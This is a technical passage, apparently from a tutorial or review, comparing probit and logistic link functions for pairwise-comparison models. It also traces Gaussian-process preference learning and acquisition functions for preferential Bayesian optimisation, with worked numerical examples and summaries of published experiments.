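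If A and B are the only options, the choice of link does not affect the predictions, because either model fits the observed share of wins, including any wrong answers. The link matters when other comparisons have already placed A well above B. If those comparisons put the gap at 4, with normal uncertainty of standard deviation 0.5, one answer in favour of B lowers the best estimate to 3.15 under the probit link but only to 3.58 under the matched logistic link.

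The probit link can also make the model overconfident after a wrong answer. The Laplace approximation, a common way to approximate a posterior, puts a normal distribution at the peak and sets its width from the curvature of the loss there. The logistic curvature is σ(g)σ(−g) whichever option won, so at large gaps even a surprising answer hardly narrows the posterior. Under the probit link, a surprising answer at a gap of 4 adds 0.95 to the curvature, compared with 0.003 under the matched logistic link. The probit figure is nearly as much as a direct measurement of the gap with normal noise of variance 1 would add.

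BoTorch, Meta's library for Bayesian optimisation, offers both links and limits these extremes. Its probit likelihood is Φ(d/√2), which assumes noise of variance 1 on each option. The code clips d/√2 to [−3, 3], which caps the gradient from a single answer at about 2.3. According to the code comments, the clipping is for numerical stability, but it also limits the influence of a wrong answer. For the logistic link, the code clips d to [−8, 8] when it computes probabilities, and the gradient needs no cap because it cannot exceed 1.

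The logistic link's gradient is bounded, but the effects of many wrong labels still add up. A link based on the Cauchy distribution limits the effect of each one further. It is among several alternatives from the choice literature listed in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024). With this link, the loss for a wrong label grows only as ln g, and its gradient shrinks towards zero as the gap g widens. Unlike the logistic and probit losses, however, this loss is not convex in the utilities, so an optimiser can stop at a solution that is not the best one.

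### Flat tails

Both links are almost flat at large gaps, so the choice probability there says very little about the exact size of the gap. Theoretical work on preferential Bayesian optimisation measures this with a constant, κ. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, define κ as the largest value of 1 divided by the slope of the link over all pairs of options. For the logistic link, 1 divided by the slope at a gap d is

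exp(d) + 2 + exp(−d).

The reciprocal of the logistic link's slope is 4 for evenly matched options. If utilities range from −5 to 5, the largest gap is 10, and κ, the largest value of this reciprocal, is about 22,000. The slope is also the Fisher information, which measures how much one comparison is expected to reveal about the gap. One comparison of evenly matched options is therefore as informative about their gap as about 5,500 comparisons of options 10 units apart.

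Kayal and colleagues consider only the logistic link, but the same definition applies to the probit. For the probit, 1 divided by the slope is √(2π) exp(d²/2), which is about 2.5 for an even match and 1.3 × 10²² at a gap of 10. Most of the difference from the logistic figure is again due to the unit. A logistic gap of 10 corresponds to a probit gap of about 5.9. With the slope measured per logistic unit, the matched value of κ is about 136 million, which is still some 6,000 times the logistic figure.

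Such numbers matter for proofs because some regret bounds, which limit the total loss from choosing worse options during the search, contain κ². However, they describe the worst case, which a good algorithm rarely encounters. Kayal and colleagues removed κ from the leading term of their bound with an algorithm that gradually restricts its comparisons to closely matched options, where the slope is steep. Under either link, comparing close pairs also avoids the region where the two models disagree most.

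### Averages over a normal distribution

The probit link has a clear advantage when the utilities themselves are uncertain and that uncertainty is normal, as in the Gaussian-process models of preferential Bayesian optimisation. Suppose the gap d has a normal distribution with mean m and variance s². The predicted probability that i beats j is the average of the link over this distribution. For the probit link it is

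∫ Φ(d) N(d; m, s²) dd = Φ(m/√(1 + s²)),

where N(d; m, s²) is the normal density. To see why, read Φ(d) as the probability that a standard normal variable Z is less than d. The integral is then the probability that Z − d is negative. If Z and d are independent, Z − d is normal with mean −m and variance 1 + s², and the formula follows.

The mean and variance of d after one more answer also have exact formulas. Let z = m/√(1 + s²) and h = φ(z)/Φ(z). If i wins, then

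new mean = m + s²h/√(1 + s²),

new variance = s² − s⁴h(h + z)/(1 + s²).

If the prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a single win for i raises the mean to 0.56 and lowers the variance to 0.68. After many overlapping comparisons, the posterior still has to be approximated, but the probit link makes each step easier.

The logistic link has no comparable formula for the average, but the integral is one-dimensional, so one can evaluate it numerically. One can also approximate σ(d) by Φ(d/1.701) and use the probit formula. For m = 2 and s = 2, this gives 0.777, while the true value is 0.775.

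Pólya-Gamma augmentation avoids replacing the link. It introduces an extra random variable ω for each comparison, with a distribution p(ω) called the Pólya-Gamma distribution, and rewrites the logistic link exactly as

σ(d) = ½ exp(d/2) ∫₀^∞ exp(−ωd²/2) p(ω) dω.

For a fixed ω, the part that depends on d is exp(d/2 − ωd²/2), which has the shape of a normal density. An answer in favour of i then acts like a measurement of the gap d with value 1/(2ω) and normal noise of variance 1/ω. If the prior on the utilities is normal, so is their posterior given all the ω values. An algorithm can therefore alternate between drawing utilities from this normal distribution and drawing new ω values given the utilities. The draws eventually follow the exact posterior, but producing enough of them takes longer than evaluating a formula. A similar method exists for the probit link, where the extra variable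 is the noisy difference that the person perceived.

Normal noise also combines well with other sources of variation. People may differ in taste, so that the gap between two options is normally distributed across people with mean m and variance s². If each person answers according to the probit link, the formula above shows that the population does too, with a larger unit of noise. An average of logistic curves over the same distribution is not a logistic curve. Statistical Horizons, a company that teaches statistics, notes that the probit link also helps in factor analysis, which explains several yes-or-no variables by a few hidden ones. It lets the analyst use the multivariate normal distribution, and there is no comparable multivariate logistic distribution. Correlated answers still cause numerical difficulties, as Cattelan notes in reviewing models for people who each judge many pairs.

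### Odds and win totals

The logistic link has simpler algebra when the utilities are fixed unknowns, because each extra unit in the utility gap multiplies the odds by e. Under the probit link, the multiplier depends on the starting gap. Increasing the gap from 0 to 1 raises the odds from 1 to 5.3, and increasing it from 1 to 2 raises them from 5.3 to 43.

The algebra of the logistic link also explains why win totals determine the fit. Under the logistic link, the log-probability that i beats j is r_i − ln(exp(r_i) + exp(r_j)), and the second term is the same whichever of the two wins. Adding up all the comparisons gives

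log-likelihood = Σ w_i r_i − Σ n_ij ln(exp(r_i) + exp(r_j)),

where w_i is the number of wins for option i, n_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j, and the second sum runs over pairs. The answers appear only in the totals w_i. Statisticians call such totals sufficient statistics.

In the earlier example with inconsistent answers, the win totals for A, B and C were 5, 4 and 3. Suppose instead that A beats C three times out of four and the other two pairs split evenly. The totals are the same, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the same scores as before. The Thurstone model gives slightly different scores, because under the probit link it also matters which options each one beat. A's lead over B is 0.211 in the earlier example and 0.215 in this one.

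*Some problems in paired comparisons and goodness of fit for logistic regression* (Butler, 1997) draws on properties of the Bradley-Terry model. In a round robin, where every option meets every other equally often, ranking the options by wins gives the same order as ranking them by Bradley-Terry strength, provided there are no ties and no advantage from being listed first. The model is also a special case of logistic regression, in which each comparison is a row of data with +1 for one option, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest. Butler compared several algorithms for fitting the model and found that Newton's method usually needed the least computation, except on the very largest data sets. Probit regression fits the Thurstone model from the same rows, but ranking by wins is not guaranteed to give the same order as ranking by Thurstone strength.

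### Choosing a link

According to Zhang and Ying, the two links are often the most accurate and the easiest to implement when the options have similar utilities. Both also extend to ties, through models described by Cattelan in which a person declares no preference if the noisy difference is smaller than some threshold. Glenn and David proposed the probit version in 1960, and Rao and Kupper the logistic version in 1967. For most purposes, then, convenience is a better reason for choosing a link than a belief about the true shape of human noise. The exceptions are applications that depend on probabilities in the tails or on the precise sizes of large gaps, which can include trained language models.

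| Situation | Usual choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from close comparisons, fitted by maximum likelihood | Either | After rescaling, the curves differ by less than 1 percentage point |
| Results that people will read as odds, or data stored as win totals | Logistic | Each unit of utility multiplies the odds by the same factor, and the totals determine the fit |
| Training on many labels, some of them wrong | Logistic | The gradient from any one answer is bounded |
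| Normal uncertainty about the utilities | Probit | The average probability and the update after one answer have exact formulas |
| Sampling from the exact posterior with a normal prior | Either | Pólya-Gamma variables for the logistic link, noisy differences for the probit |
| Correlated noise, or normal differences in taste between people | Probit | Sums and differences of jointly normal variables are normal |
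| Choices from several options, or whole rankings | Logistic, as the Plackett-Luce model | The probabilities are simple fractions and products |
| Several options that include near-duplicates | Probit, with correlated noise | It avoids independence of irrelevant alternatives, at the cost of harder integrals |

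## Gaussian processes learn from comparisons, 2005 to 2012

The fits described so far give each option its own score, so comparing A with B provides no information about an unseen option. In *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Chu and Ghahramani (2005) instead treated utility as a function r(x) of an option's features x, such as a machine's settings, and put a Gaussian-process prior on that function. Most preferential Bayesian optimisation is based on this model.

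### The model step by step

The prior has mean zero, and a function called the kernel supplies the covariance between the utilities of any two options. Chu and Ghahramani's main example is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(κ/2) × (the squared distance between x and x′)).

The correlation between two options is 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. A larger κ makes it fall faster. With κ = 1, two options 0.67 apart have a correlation of 0.8.

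The likelihood is Thurstone's Case V, so an answer in favour of x over x′ has probability Φ(z), where z = (r(x) − r(x′))/(√2 σ) and σ is again the size of the noise.

The next step finds the most probable utilities, the peak of the posterior. If r lists the utilities of the n options in the data and K is their covariance matrix, the peak minimises

S(r) = −Σ ln Φ(z_k) + ½ rᵀK⁻¹r,

where the sum runs over the comparisons. The first term is the loss from the answers. The second grows when utilities are large or when similar options have very different ones. Chu and Ghahramani prove that S is convex, so Newton's method can find the minimum.

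At the peak, each answer pushes the winner's utility up and the loser's down with equal force, and surprising answers push harder. If β_i is the net push on option i, the estimated utility of any option x is

k(x, x_1)β_1 + … + k(x, x_n)β_n.

The formula also covers options outside the data. An unseen option gets a high estimate if it resembles options that won.

The Laplace approximation at this peak has the covariance matrix (K⁻¹ + Λ)⁻¹, where Λ contains the second derivatives of the loss from the answers. For a new pair, the utility gap is then normally distributed with mean m and variance v, and the predicted probability is Φ(m/√(2σ² + v)).

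The largest part of the computation grows with n³, where n is the number of distinct options. Asking more questions about the same options adds little to it.

### Two options, worked exactly

A case with only two options shows how much the Laplace approximation loses. Let the utilities of A and B have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1, and let A beat B with probability Φ(d), where d is the gap. (This sets σ to 1/√2.) The prior variance of the gap is 2. After A wins once, the exact posterior density of the gap is

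2 Φ(d) N(d; 0, 2).

The factor of 2 appears because A's chance of winning was one half before the comparison. The update formulas for the probit link give this density a mean of 2/√3 × √(2/π) = 0.921 and a variance of 1.151.

The chance that A wins again also has an exact formula. Add the noise to the gap in each of the two comparisons. The two noisy gaps have variance 3 each and covariance 2, so their correlation is 2/3. The probability that the second is positive, given that the first was, is

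1/2 + arcsin(2/3)/π = 0.732.

The Laplace approximation starts from the peak, where φ(d)/Φ(d) = d/2, which gives d = 0.765. The curvature there is 0.5 from the prior plus 0.439 from the answer, so the approximate variance is 1/0.939 = 1.065. The last column of the table instead uses a normal distribution with the exact mean and variance.

| After one win for A | Exact | Laplace | Normal with exact mean and variance |
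|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the distribution | 0.921 | 0.765 | 0.921 |
| Variance | 1.151 | 1.065 | 1.151 |
| Central 95% interval for the gap | −1.0 to 3.2 | −1.3 to 2.8 | −1.2 to 3.0 |
| Probability that A is better | 80.4% | 77.1% | 80.5% |
| Probability that A wins again | 73.2% | 70.3% | 73.5% |

The answer makes negative gaps unlikely but hardly affects large positive ones, so the exact posterior has a longer tail on the positive side and its mean lies above its peak. The Laplace approximation is centred on the peak, so it underestimates A's lead. A correctly centred normal distribution nearly removes the error in the two probabilities, which shows that most of that error comes from the misplaced centre. Its interval still differs from the exact one at both ends, which matters for search rules that rely on an optimistic estimate of each option.

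### Choosing the kernel settings

Chu and Ghahramani also have to estimate the settings κ and σ from the data, so they choose the values that maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of all the answers averaged over the prior on utilities.

In the two-option example with σ = 1/√2, A wins twice with probability 0.366, and A wins first and B second with probability 0.134. If the noise were so large that every answer was a coin toss, both probabilities would be 0.25. With no noise, they would be 0.5 and 0. Consistent answers therefore favour a small σ, and contradictory answers favour a large one.

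With many comparisons, the exact marginal likelihood is a high-dimensional integral. The Laplace approximation replaces it with

exp(−S at the peak) / √(the determinant of I + KΛ),

where I is the identity matrix. After the single win for A, this gives 0.490, close to the exact value of 0.5. The formula has derivatives, so a standard optimiser can adjust the settings even when there are many. Chu and Ghahramani use this to give each feature its own κ, a technique called automatic relevance determination. A κ near zero means that the feature has almost no effect on utility.

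### Tests on recorded numbers

To test the method, Chu and Ghahramani took five data sets with a numerical target, such as house prices, and treated the item with the higher value as the preferred one. They trained on randomly chosen pairs, tested on 20,000 other pairs and repeated this 20 times. The rival method used a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by as wide a margin as possible. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each method ordered wrongly.

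| Data set | Training pairs | Features | Support vector machine | Gaussian process | Gaussian process, one κ per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyrimidines | 100 | 27 | 16.0 | 14.4 | 16.6 |
| Triazines | 300 | 60 | 20.4 | 17.8 | 18.3 |
| Computer processors | 500 | 6 | 15.3 | 12.1 | 12.9 |
| Boston house prices | 700 | 13 | 13.3 | 12.9 | 10.4 |
| Abalone | 1,000 | 10 | 18.8 | 17.3 | 17.4 |

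The Gaussian process with a single κ was significantly better on the triazines, processors and abalone datasets. Using separate values of κ clearly helped only on the house-price dataset.

A further test used 201 medical documents that experts had graded as definitely, possibly or not relevant to a query. The Gaussian process and the support vector machine made similar numbers of errors. The support vector machine's running time grew roughly as the number of pairs to the power 2.2, so ten times as many pairs took about 160 times as long. The Gaussian process took almost the same time however many pairs there were, because the documents stayed the same.

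Chu and Ghahramani also ranked labels for each item, using a separate Gaussian process for each label. On artificial data with up to ten labels, their method was clearly more accurate than the support vector machine.

The preferences in these experiments all came from recorded numbers, grades or formulas. The experiments are good evidence that the model can generalise from pairs, but they don't test whether the probit link describes how people choose.

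### Interactive search for artists

Chu and Ghahramani picked training pairs at random in their experiments and suggested, as future work, choosing the pair whose answer would most reduce uncertainty about the utilities. In *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data*, Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh (2007) had the narrower goal of finding, in as few trials as possible, an item that a person values highly. Learning the whole utility function would waste questions on options the person would never want.

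Their algorithm therefore maximises expected improvement at each query. The expected improvement of an option is the average amount by which its utility exceeds that of the current best option, counting any shortfall as zero. If the difference between the two has a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, this average is

mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s).

An option with m = 0.1 and s = 0.2 probably beats the current best by a little, and its expected improvement is 0.14. A much less certain option with m = −0.2 and s = 1 has an expected improvement of 0.31, so the algorithm tries the second option, although its estimated utility is lower. If its s were also 0.2, its expected improvement would be only 0.017, and the algorithm would choose the first option instead.

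The researchers built the algorithm into a tool for digital artists who render materials. The space of possible settings is continuous, so the tool needed a model that generalises to images nobody has rendered yet.

Brochu, Brochu and de Freitas (2010), in *A Bayesian Interactive Optimization Approach to Procedural Animation Design*, applied the approach to animated fluids. The user sees a gallery of animations with different settings and indicates which look better. The main addition is a prior that draws on earlier sessions or expert knowledge, so a new user does not start from nothing. Brochu and colleagues found that the system improved even when users were looking for a variety of target animations. Brochu's thesis, *Interactive Bayesian optimization* (2010), reports that such interfaces are much more efficient than the usual practice of adjusting the parameters by hand, even for people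 with little knowledge of the field.

### A pair as a single input

In 2011 Neil Houlsby and colleagues showed that learning from comparisons can be treated as ordinary classification. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, explain the construction. Take the pair [x, y] as one input and model its gap, q(x, y) = r(x) − r(y), directly. Differences of jointly normal variables are jointly normal, so a Gaussian process on r implies a Gaussian process on q. Its kernel, called the preference kernel, is the covariance between two gaps:

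k_pref([x, y], [x′, y′]) = k(x, x′) + k(y, y′) − k(x, y′) − k(y, x′).

The answer is then a yes-or-no label on the pair, and any software for Gaussian-process classification can fit the model. Its predictions are the same as those of the probit model on utilities.

To see how the kernel spreads information, add an unseen option C to the two-option example, with a correlation of 0.8 with A and none with B. The gap between C and B has a prior covariance of 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 with the gap between A and B. After A beats B once, the probability that C would beat B is

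1/2 + arcsin(1.8/3)/π = 0.705.

This is only slightly less than the 0.732 for A itself, although nobody has looked at C.

The preference kernel also rules out cycles in the underlying utilities. Benavoli and Azzimonti compared it with two standard classifiers that take a pair as input but have no such constraint. They simulated a person whose comfort at home depended on temperature and humidity, then trained each model on 130 comparisons and tested it on 60 more. They repeated this 50 times. The preference kernel predicted 95% of the test answers correctly, against 86% for a standard Gaussian-process classifier and 85% for a small neural network. When the training data implied an answer by transitivity, the preference kernel always predicted it correctly, and the other two did so 94% of the time. The simulated person had a utility function, so the test favoured the model that assumes one.

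For people whose preferences may really be cyclic, the tutorial describes another kernel, k(x, x′)k(y, y′) − k(x, y′)k(y, x′). It allows cycles, but swapping the two options still reverses the predicted preference. Benavoli and Azzimonti argue that modelling the causes of apparent inconsistency, such as noise or conflicting goals, is usually more accurate than abandoning utility functions.

### Choosing queries by information gain

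Houlsby and colleagues also gave a practical formula for the most informative query. Let p = Φ(d) be the probability of an answer if the gap d were known, and let h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) be the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer in bits. The information gain from a query is

h(average of p) − average of h(p),

with both averages over the posterior for d. The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the part that would remain even if the utilities were known, because it comes from the person's own noise. The difference equals the expected reduction in uncertainty about the utilities, which is what Chu and Ghahramani had proposed to maximise, but computing it requires only averages over one gap.

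| Query, after A has beaten B once | Chance of the likelier answer | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two new, unrelated options | 50% | 0.41 bits |
| C against B | 70.5% | 0.28 bits |
| A against B again | 73.2% | 0.25 bits |
| Two new options with a correlation of 0.99 | 50% | 0.01 bits |

The first and last queries both have completely unpredictable answers, but the last is nearly worthless. Its two options are almost certainly about equally good, so the answer would be mostly noise. A rule that selects the query with the least predictable answer would rank these queries equally.

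Information gain rewards learning about poor options as much as about good ones, so an optimiser usually also needs a criterion that favours good options. Later acquisition functions combine the two in different ways.

### The exact posterior

For over a decade, most of this work relied on approximations because the posterior is not normal. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2021), in *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes*, proved that the posterior under the probit link is exactly a skew Gaussian process. The utilities at any finite set of points follow a skew-normal distribution, whose density is a normal density multiplied by a normal cumulative probability and rescaled. The density 2Φ(d)N(d; 0, 2) from the two-option example is the simplest case.

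The result follows from treating the noisy gaps as hidden measurements. Before any answers are observed, the utilities and the noisy gaps are jointly normal. Each answer gives only the sign of one noisy gap. If the winner of each pair is listed first, the posterior is the distribution of the utilities given that every noisy gap is positive. Conditioning a joint normal distribution in this way produces the skew-normal form.

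This also gives a way to draw samples. The algorithm first draws the noisy gaps from a normal distribution restricted to positive values, then draws the utilities as if the noisy gaps were ordinary measurements. In the two-option example, the noisy gap has variance 3, so its mean, given that it is positive, is √3 × √(2/π) = 1.382. The true gap has prior variance 2, so its best estimate is 2/3 of the noisy gap. The exact posterior mean is therefore 2/3 × 1.382 = 0.921.

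The restricted draws are difficult because drawing from the full distribution and discarding the failures would take exponentially longer as comparisons accumulate. Benavoli and colleagues therefore used a sampler that never rejects a draw. Their method reuses the same draws of the noisy gaps for every new option, so evaluating an acquisition function at many points takes little computation. But it has to factorise a matrix with one row per comparison, whereas Chu and Ghahramani's matrix has one row per distinct option. The exact marginal likelihood also becomes impractical for large data sets, so Benavoli and colleagues replaced it with a bound computed from random groups of about 30 comparisons.

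They first compared the exact posterior with the Laplace approximation on a one-dimensional function after seven comparisons, using the same kernel settings for both. The Laplace approximation heavily underestimated the mean at one point. In a short search starting from the same seven comparisons, the skewness of the gap between a candidate and the current best reached −1.3, compared with zero for a normal distribution and about 0.27 in the two-option example. At the second query, an acquisition function based on the exact posterior selected a point close to the maximum, while the same function based on the Laplace approximation selected one at the edge of the search space.

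Benavoli and colleagues then ran searches on six standard test functions with one to six dimensions. Each search began with ten random comparisons, and they repeated it 20 times. The exact posterior gave better results than the Laplace approximation on every function, with every acquisition function they tried, and took less computing time. But the test functions were artificial, with no human judges, and the Laplace approximation was the only alternative they tested. The two-option example suggests that a better-placed normal distribution could provide part of the improvement. However, Benavoli and Azzimonti's tutorial cites a 2023 study by Takeno and colleagues in which sampling was also more accurate than other normal approximations, including expectation propagation, which adjusts the mean and variance one answer at a time.

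The exact result depends on the probit link. With the logistic link, the posterior has no comparable formula.

### The model in BoTorch

Current software still uses much of the 2005 method. The pairwise model in BoTorch finds the most probable utilities and applies the Laplace approximation, with the probit link as the default. It takes a list of options with their features and a list of pairs of row numbers, each pair giving the winner first.

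Chu and Ghahramani set the unit of utility by fixing the prior variance at 1 and estimating the noise σ. BoTorch instead fixes σ at 1 and estimates the prior variance, which it calls the output scale. The two choices are equivalent because only the ratio of prior variance to noise variance matters, but parameter values from one must be rescaled for use in the other. In the two-option example, an output scale of 1 gives A exactly a 2/3 chance of winning again, and recovering 0.732 requires an output scale of 2.

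The output scale starts at 1 and must stay between 0.005 and 200. According to the code comments, the starting value is a rule of thumb to keep predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1. Each feature has its own length scale, which plays the role of a separate κ, and a gamma prior discourages extreme values. To find the peak, the code starts from each option's standardised number of wins, adds a little random noise and applies a standard equation solver. It also merges options whose features are almost identical, so they share one utility.

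### Indifference and shared noise

The standard model assumes that people always express a preference and that each answer has independent noise. Benavoli and Azzimonti's tutorial gives alternatives to both assumptions.

People may be unable to tell two similar options apart. Luce proposed in 1956 that a person prefers x to y only if r(x) exceeds r(y) by more than a threshold δ. If neither value exceeds the other by more than δ, the person reports no noticeable difference. Such reports are not transitive. Someone may notice no difference between 15 °C and 17 °C, or between 17 °C and 19 °C, but prefer 19 °C to 15 °C.

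In the tutorial's version, each answer limits the utilities to a region. A preference requires a gap above δ, and a report of no difference requires a gap between −δ and δ. The posterior is the Gaussian-process prior restricted to the region that satisfies all the answers, and the rejection-free sampler works here too. Reports of no difference are useful because they show that two utilities are close. But the model has no random noise, so a single contradictory answer can leave no utilities that satisfy all the answers. The probit model is safer when people have to choose even if they see no difference, because it treats the resulting mistakes as noise.

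The assumption that each comparison has fresh noise can fail when something affects an option every time it appears. Suppose that A, B and C are equally good. With fresh noise, A beats both B and C with probability 1/4. If each option instead has a single noise value that applies to all its comparisons, the probability is 1/3, because A wins both whenever its value is the highest of the three. Several wins by the same option are therefore weaker evidence that it is good when the noise is shared across its comparisons.

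Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated this with temperatures from 10 °C to 25 °C, adding a fixed random disturbance to each temperature's utility, as draughts in a house might. They fitted two models to 80 different pairs. The model with shared noise recovered the shape of the true utility function. The standard probit model fitted the disturbances as if they were real preferences, and its uncertainty was much too small.

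## Choosing the next comparison, 2017 to 2026

Preferential Bayesian optimisation repeats the same few steps, whichever model and acquisition function it uses:

1. Ask the person to compare a few randomly chosen pairs of options.
2. Fit the model to all the answers so far.
3. Find the pair with the highest value of the acquisition function.
4. Ask the person to compare that pair, and add the answer to the data.
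5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget of questions runs out. Then refit the model and return the option it rates highest.

Most of the research since 2017 concerns step 3.

### Duels

Chu and Ghahramani's model gives each option one utility. González and colleagues, who named preferential Bayesian optimisation in 2017, instead fitted a Gaussian process to pairs of options, which they called duels. The process takes the features of both options as input, and the logistic function converts its output into the probability that the first option wins.

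A model of duels has no utility to maximise, so González and colleagues scored each option by its average probability of beating a random opponent, which they called the soft-Copeland score. If A, B and C have Bradley-Terry strengths of 4, 2 and 1, and a duel between an option and itself counts as even, the scores are 0.66, 0.50 and 0.34. Whenever utilities exist, the score rises with utility, so the same option has the highest score and the highest utility.

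The two approaches can disagree when no set of utilities fits. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, while B beats C 99% of the time. A beats each of the others more often than not, but its score is 0.51, while B's is 0.66.

The best of their acquisition functions, duelling Thompson sampling, picks the two options separately. It draws one random function from the posterior and takes the option that scores highest under that function. It then picks the opponent against which the first option's probability of winning is most uncertain. Like information gain, this rule does not favour a pair just because the answer is hard to predict.

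González and colleagues tested the method on four standard functions with one or two inputs, with simulated answers and a budget of 200 duels. Duelling Thompson sampling consistently performed best, ahead of random duels and Brochu's expected-improvement method. They also tried Sparring, an algorithm that learns about each option separately. On one function with 900 options, Sparring made no progress until it had tried every option, and it needed about 4,000 duels to come close to converging.

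Modelling duels doubles the number of inputs, so a problem with five inputs needs a model with ten. Computing the score also requires averaging over all possible opponents, which becomes impractical with more than a few inputs. Most later methods returned to modelling one utility per option.

### The best of the options shown

Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, proposed an acquisition function with a simple definition. The name stands for the expected utility of the best option, and q is the number of options in the query:

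qEUBO(x_1, …, x_q) = the posterior mean of max(r(x_1), …, r(x_q)).

For two options, this equals the estimated utility of the first plus the expected improvement of the second over the first. Brochu's method used the same kind of expected improvement but fixed the first option as the best one so far, whereas qEUBO chooses both options together.

The definition doesn't mention learning, yet the query that maximises qEUBO is the best possible last question if the person answers without noise. Let the value of a query be the expected utility of the option that the algorithm will recommend after hearing the answer. The proof compares this value with qEUBO in two steps:

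- The algorithm could always recommend the winner. Without noise, the winner is the better option of the pair, so the value of any query is at least its qEUBO.
- Take any query, and let y be the option recommended after one answer and z the option recommended after the other. The better of y and z is at least as good as whichever of them the algorithm ends up recommending. The value of the original query is therefore at most the qEUBO of the pair y and z.

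No query can thus be worth more than the highest qEUBO, and the query that attains it is worth at least that much.

With noise, the person sometimes picks the worse option. Astudillo and colleagues assume that the person chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), where λ is the size of the noise and equals 1 in the usual Bradley-Terry formula. They prove that the value of the query chosen by qEUBO is at most λC below that of the best noise-free query, where C is about 0.28 for two options, 0.60 for four and 0.81 for six. For two options, λC is the largest average loss from recommending the person's choice. This loss peaks when the options differ by 1.28λ and the person picks the worse one 22% of the time, because mistakes are less serious at smaller gaps and rarer at larger ones.

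This guarantee covers a single question. For a whole search, Astudillo and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall of the recommended option falls faster than 1/n as the number of comparisons n grows. The proof requires a finite set of options and a limit on how close to random the answers can be. Their experiments use a Gaussian process with the logistic link, which does not meet the second condition because two utilities can be arbitrarily close.

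### Why ordinary expected improvement can get stuck

Many researchers had borrowed qEI from ordinary Bayesian optimisation. It measures how much the best option in the query is expected to improve on the best current estimate. Astudillo and colleagues construct a case where qEI never finds the best option overall.

Suppose option S, the status quo, has a known utility of 0. Options A and B are new. There is a 30% chance that both are better than S, with utilities of 1 and 0.5 in an unknown order, and a 70% chance that both are worse, with utilities of −0.5 and −1.

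| Query | qEI | qEUBO |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.300 | −0.050 |
| S against A | 0.225 | 0.225 |

qEI compares A with B, which shows which of them is better but not whether either is better than S. The same calculation favours the same pair after every answer, so the algorithm recommends S forever and loses 0.3 on average. qEUBO counts the likely bad outcomes too, and compares A with S. In ordinary Bayesian optimisation there is little reason to measure S again, because its value is already known. With comparisons, S is useful as a reference point.

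Astudillo and colleagues compared qEUBO with four other acquisition functions and random queries on six problems with four to seven inputs. Three were standard test functions and three came from real data, including 100 human judgements about which of two particle animations looked more like fire. The answers always came from a fitted model or formula, with added noise. After 150 queries, each comparing two options, qEUBO led on five of the six problems, and qEI was usually second. The lead was largest when the noise was low.

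qEUBO took between 7 and 12 seconds to choose each query. Multinomial predictive entropy search, which looks for the query that reveals most about the location of the maximum, took between 13 and 25 seconds. A program can hide some of this delay by computing the next query for each possible answer while the person is still deciding.

### Allowing for noise in the next answer

qEUBO ignores the possibility that the next answer will be wrong. The knowledge gradient, an older acquisition function, takes it into account. It is the expected rise in the highest estimated utility after the next answer, with noise included. Researchers had considered it too hard to compute for comparisons, because the posterior after an answer is not normal.

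Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, showed that it has an exact formula under the probit link. There are only two possible answers, and the new mean after each one follows from the earlier update formula for a single gap. Let the gap between x_1 and x_2 have mean m and variance s², and let z = m/√(1 + s²). If x_1 wins, the estimated utility of any option x rises by

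φ(z)/Φ(z) × Cov(r(x), r(x_1) − r(x_2))/√(1 + s²).

The algorithm then searches for four options at once: the two to compare and the two it would recommend, one for each possible answer. The formula is exact only for the next step, since the current posterior is a normal approximation.

A small example shows how much noise can matter. Suppose the utility of a setting x is bx − x², where b is unknown and has a standard normal distribution. The best setting is b/2, and b has mean 0, so the current best guess is x = 0, with utility 0. The person prefers one setting to another with probability Φ(d), where d is the first setting's utility minus the second's.

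| Settings compared | Expected gain, no noise | Expected gain, with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and −0.4 (chosen by qEUBO) | 0.159 | 0.062 |
| 2 and −2 | 0.159 | 0.150 |

Both queries test whether b is positive. The settings 2 and −2 are probably both poor, but they differ so much that the answer is usually right. Noise of this size corresponds to a λ of about 0.59, at which the guarantee for qEUBO permits a loss of 0.16, as much as the entire gain available.

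Wu and Gardner saw a similar pattern on a function with two inputs. Once qEUBO had found the promising region, it compared almost identical settings, while the knowledge gradient compared settings on either side of the estimated best. However, the knowledge gradient allowed for noise when the simulated answers had none, and qEUBO ended slightly closer to the optimum, with a shortfall of 0.0182 against 0.0191. The benefit of allowing for noise therefore depends on estimating its size correctly.

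Wu and Gardner used six test functions with two to seven inputs and set the noise so that 10% of comparisons between very good options were wrong. The knowledge gradient did best on all but one function and remained competitive when they raised the error rate to 30%. A version of expected improvement also did well, so the trap described above may be uncommon in practice.

### More than two options at a time

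People can also pick the best of several options. Siivola, Dhaka and colleagues (2020), in *Preferential Batch Bayesian Optimization*, give the example of food products, which a company makes in small batches and has to test together while they are fresh. Their likelihood extends Thurstone's Case V. Each option in the batch gets one noisy score with normal noise of standard deviation σ, and the person picks the highest:

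P(j is chosen) = ∫ N(y; r_j, σ²) × (the product of Φ((y − r_i)/σ) over all other options i) dy.

Here y is the noisy score of option j, and each factor is the probability that another option's noisy score is lower. Because the noise terms are independent, the integral is one-dimensional for any batch size. For a complete or partial ranking, the likelihood is the probability that the noisy scores fall in the observed order, which generally requires a harder integral.

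Choosing one option from six implies five pairwise comparisons, but they aren't independent because they all share the winner's noise. Siivola and colleagues used the product of the pairwise probabilities as a quick lower bound in one of their approximations. In an example with two batches, the resulting posterior was too narrow.

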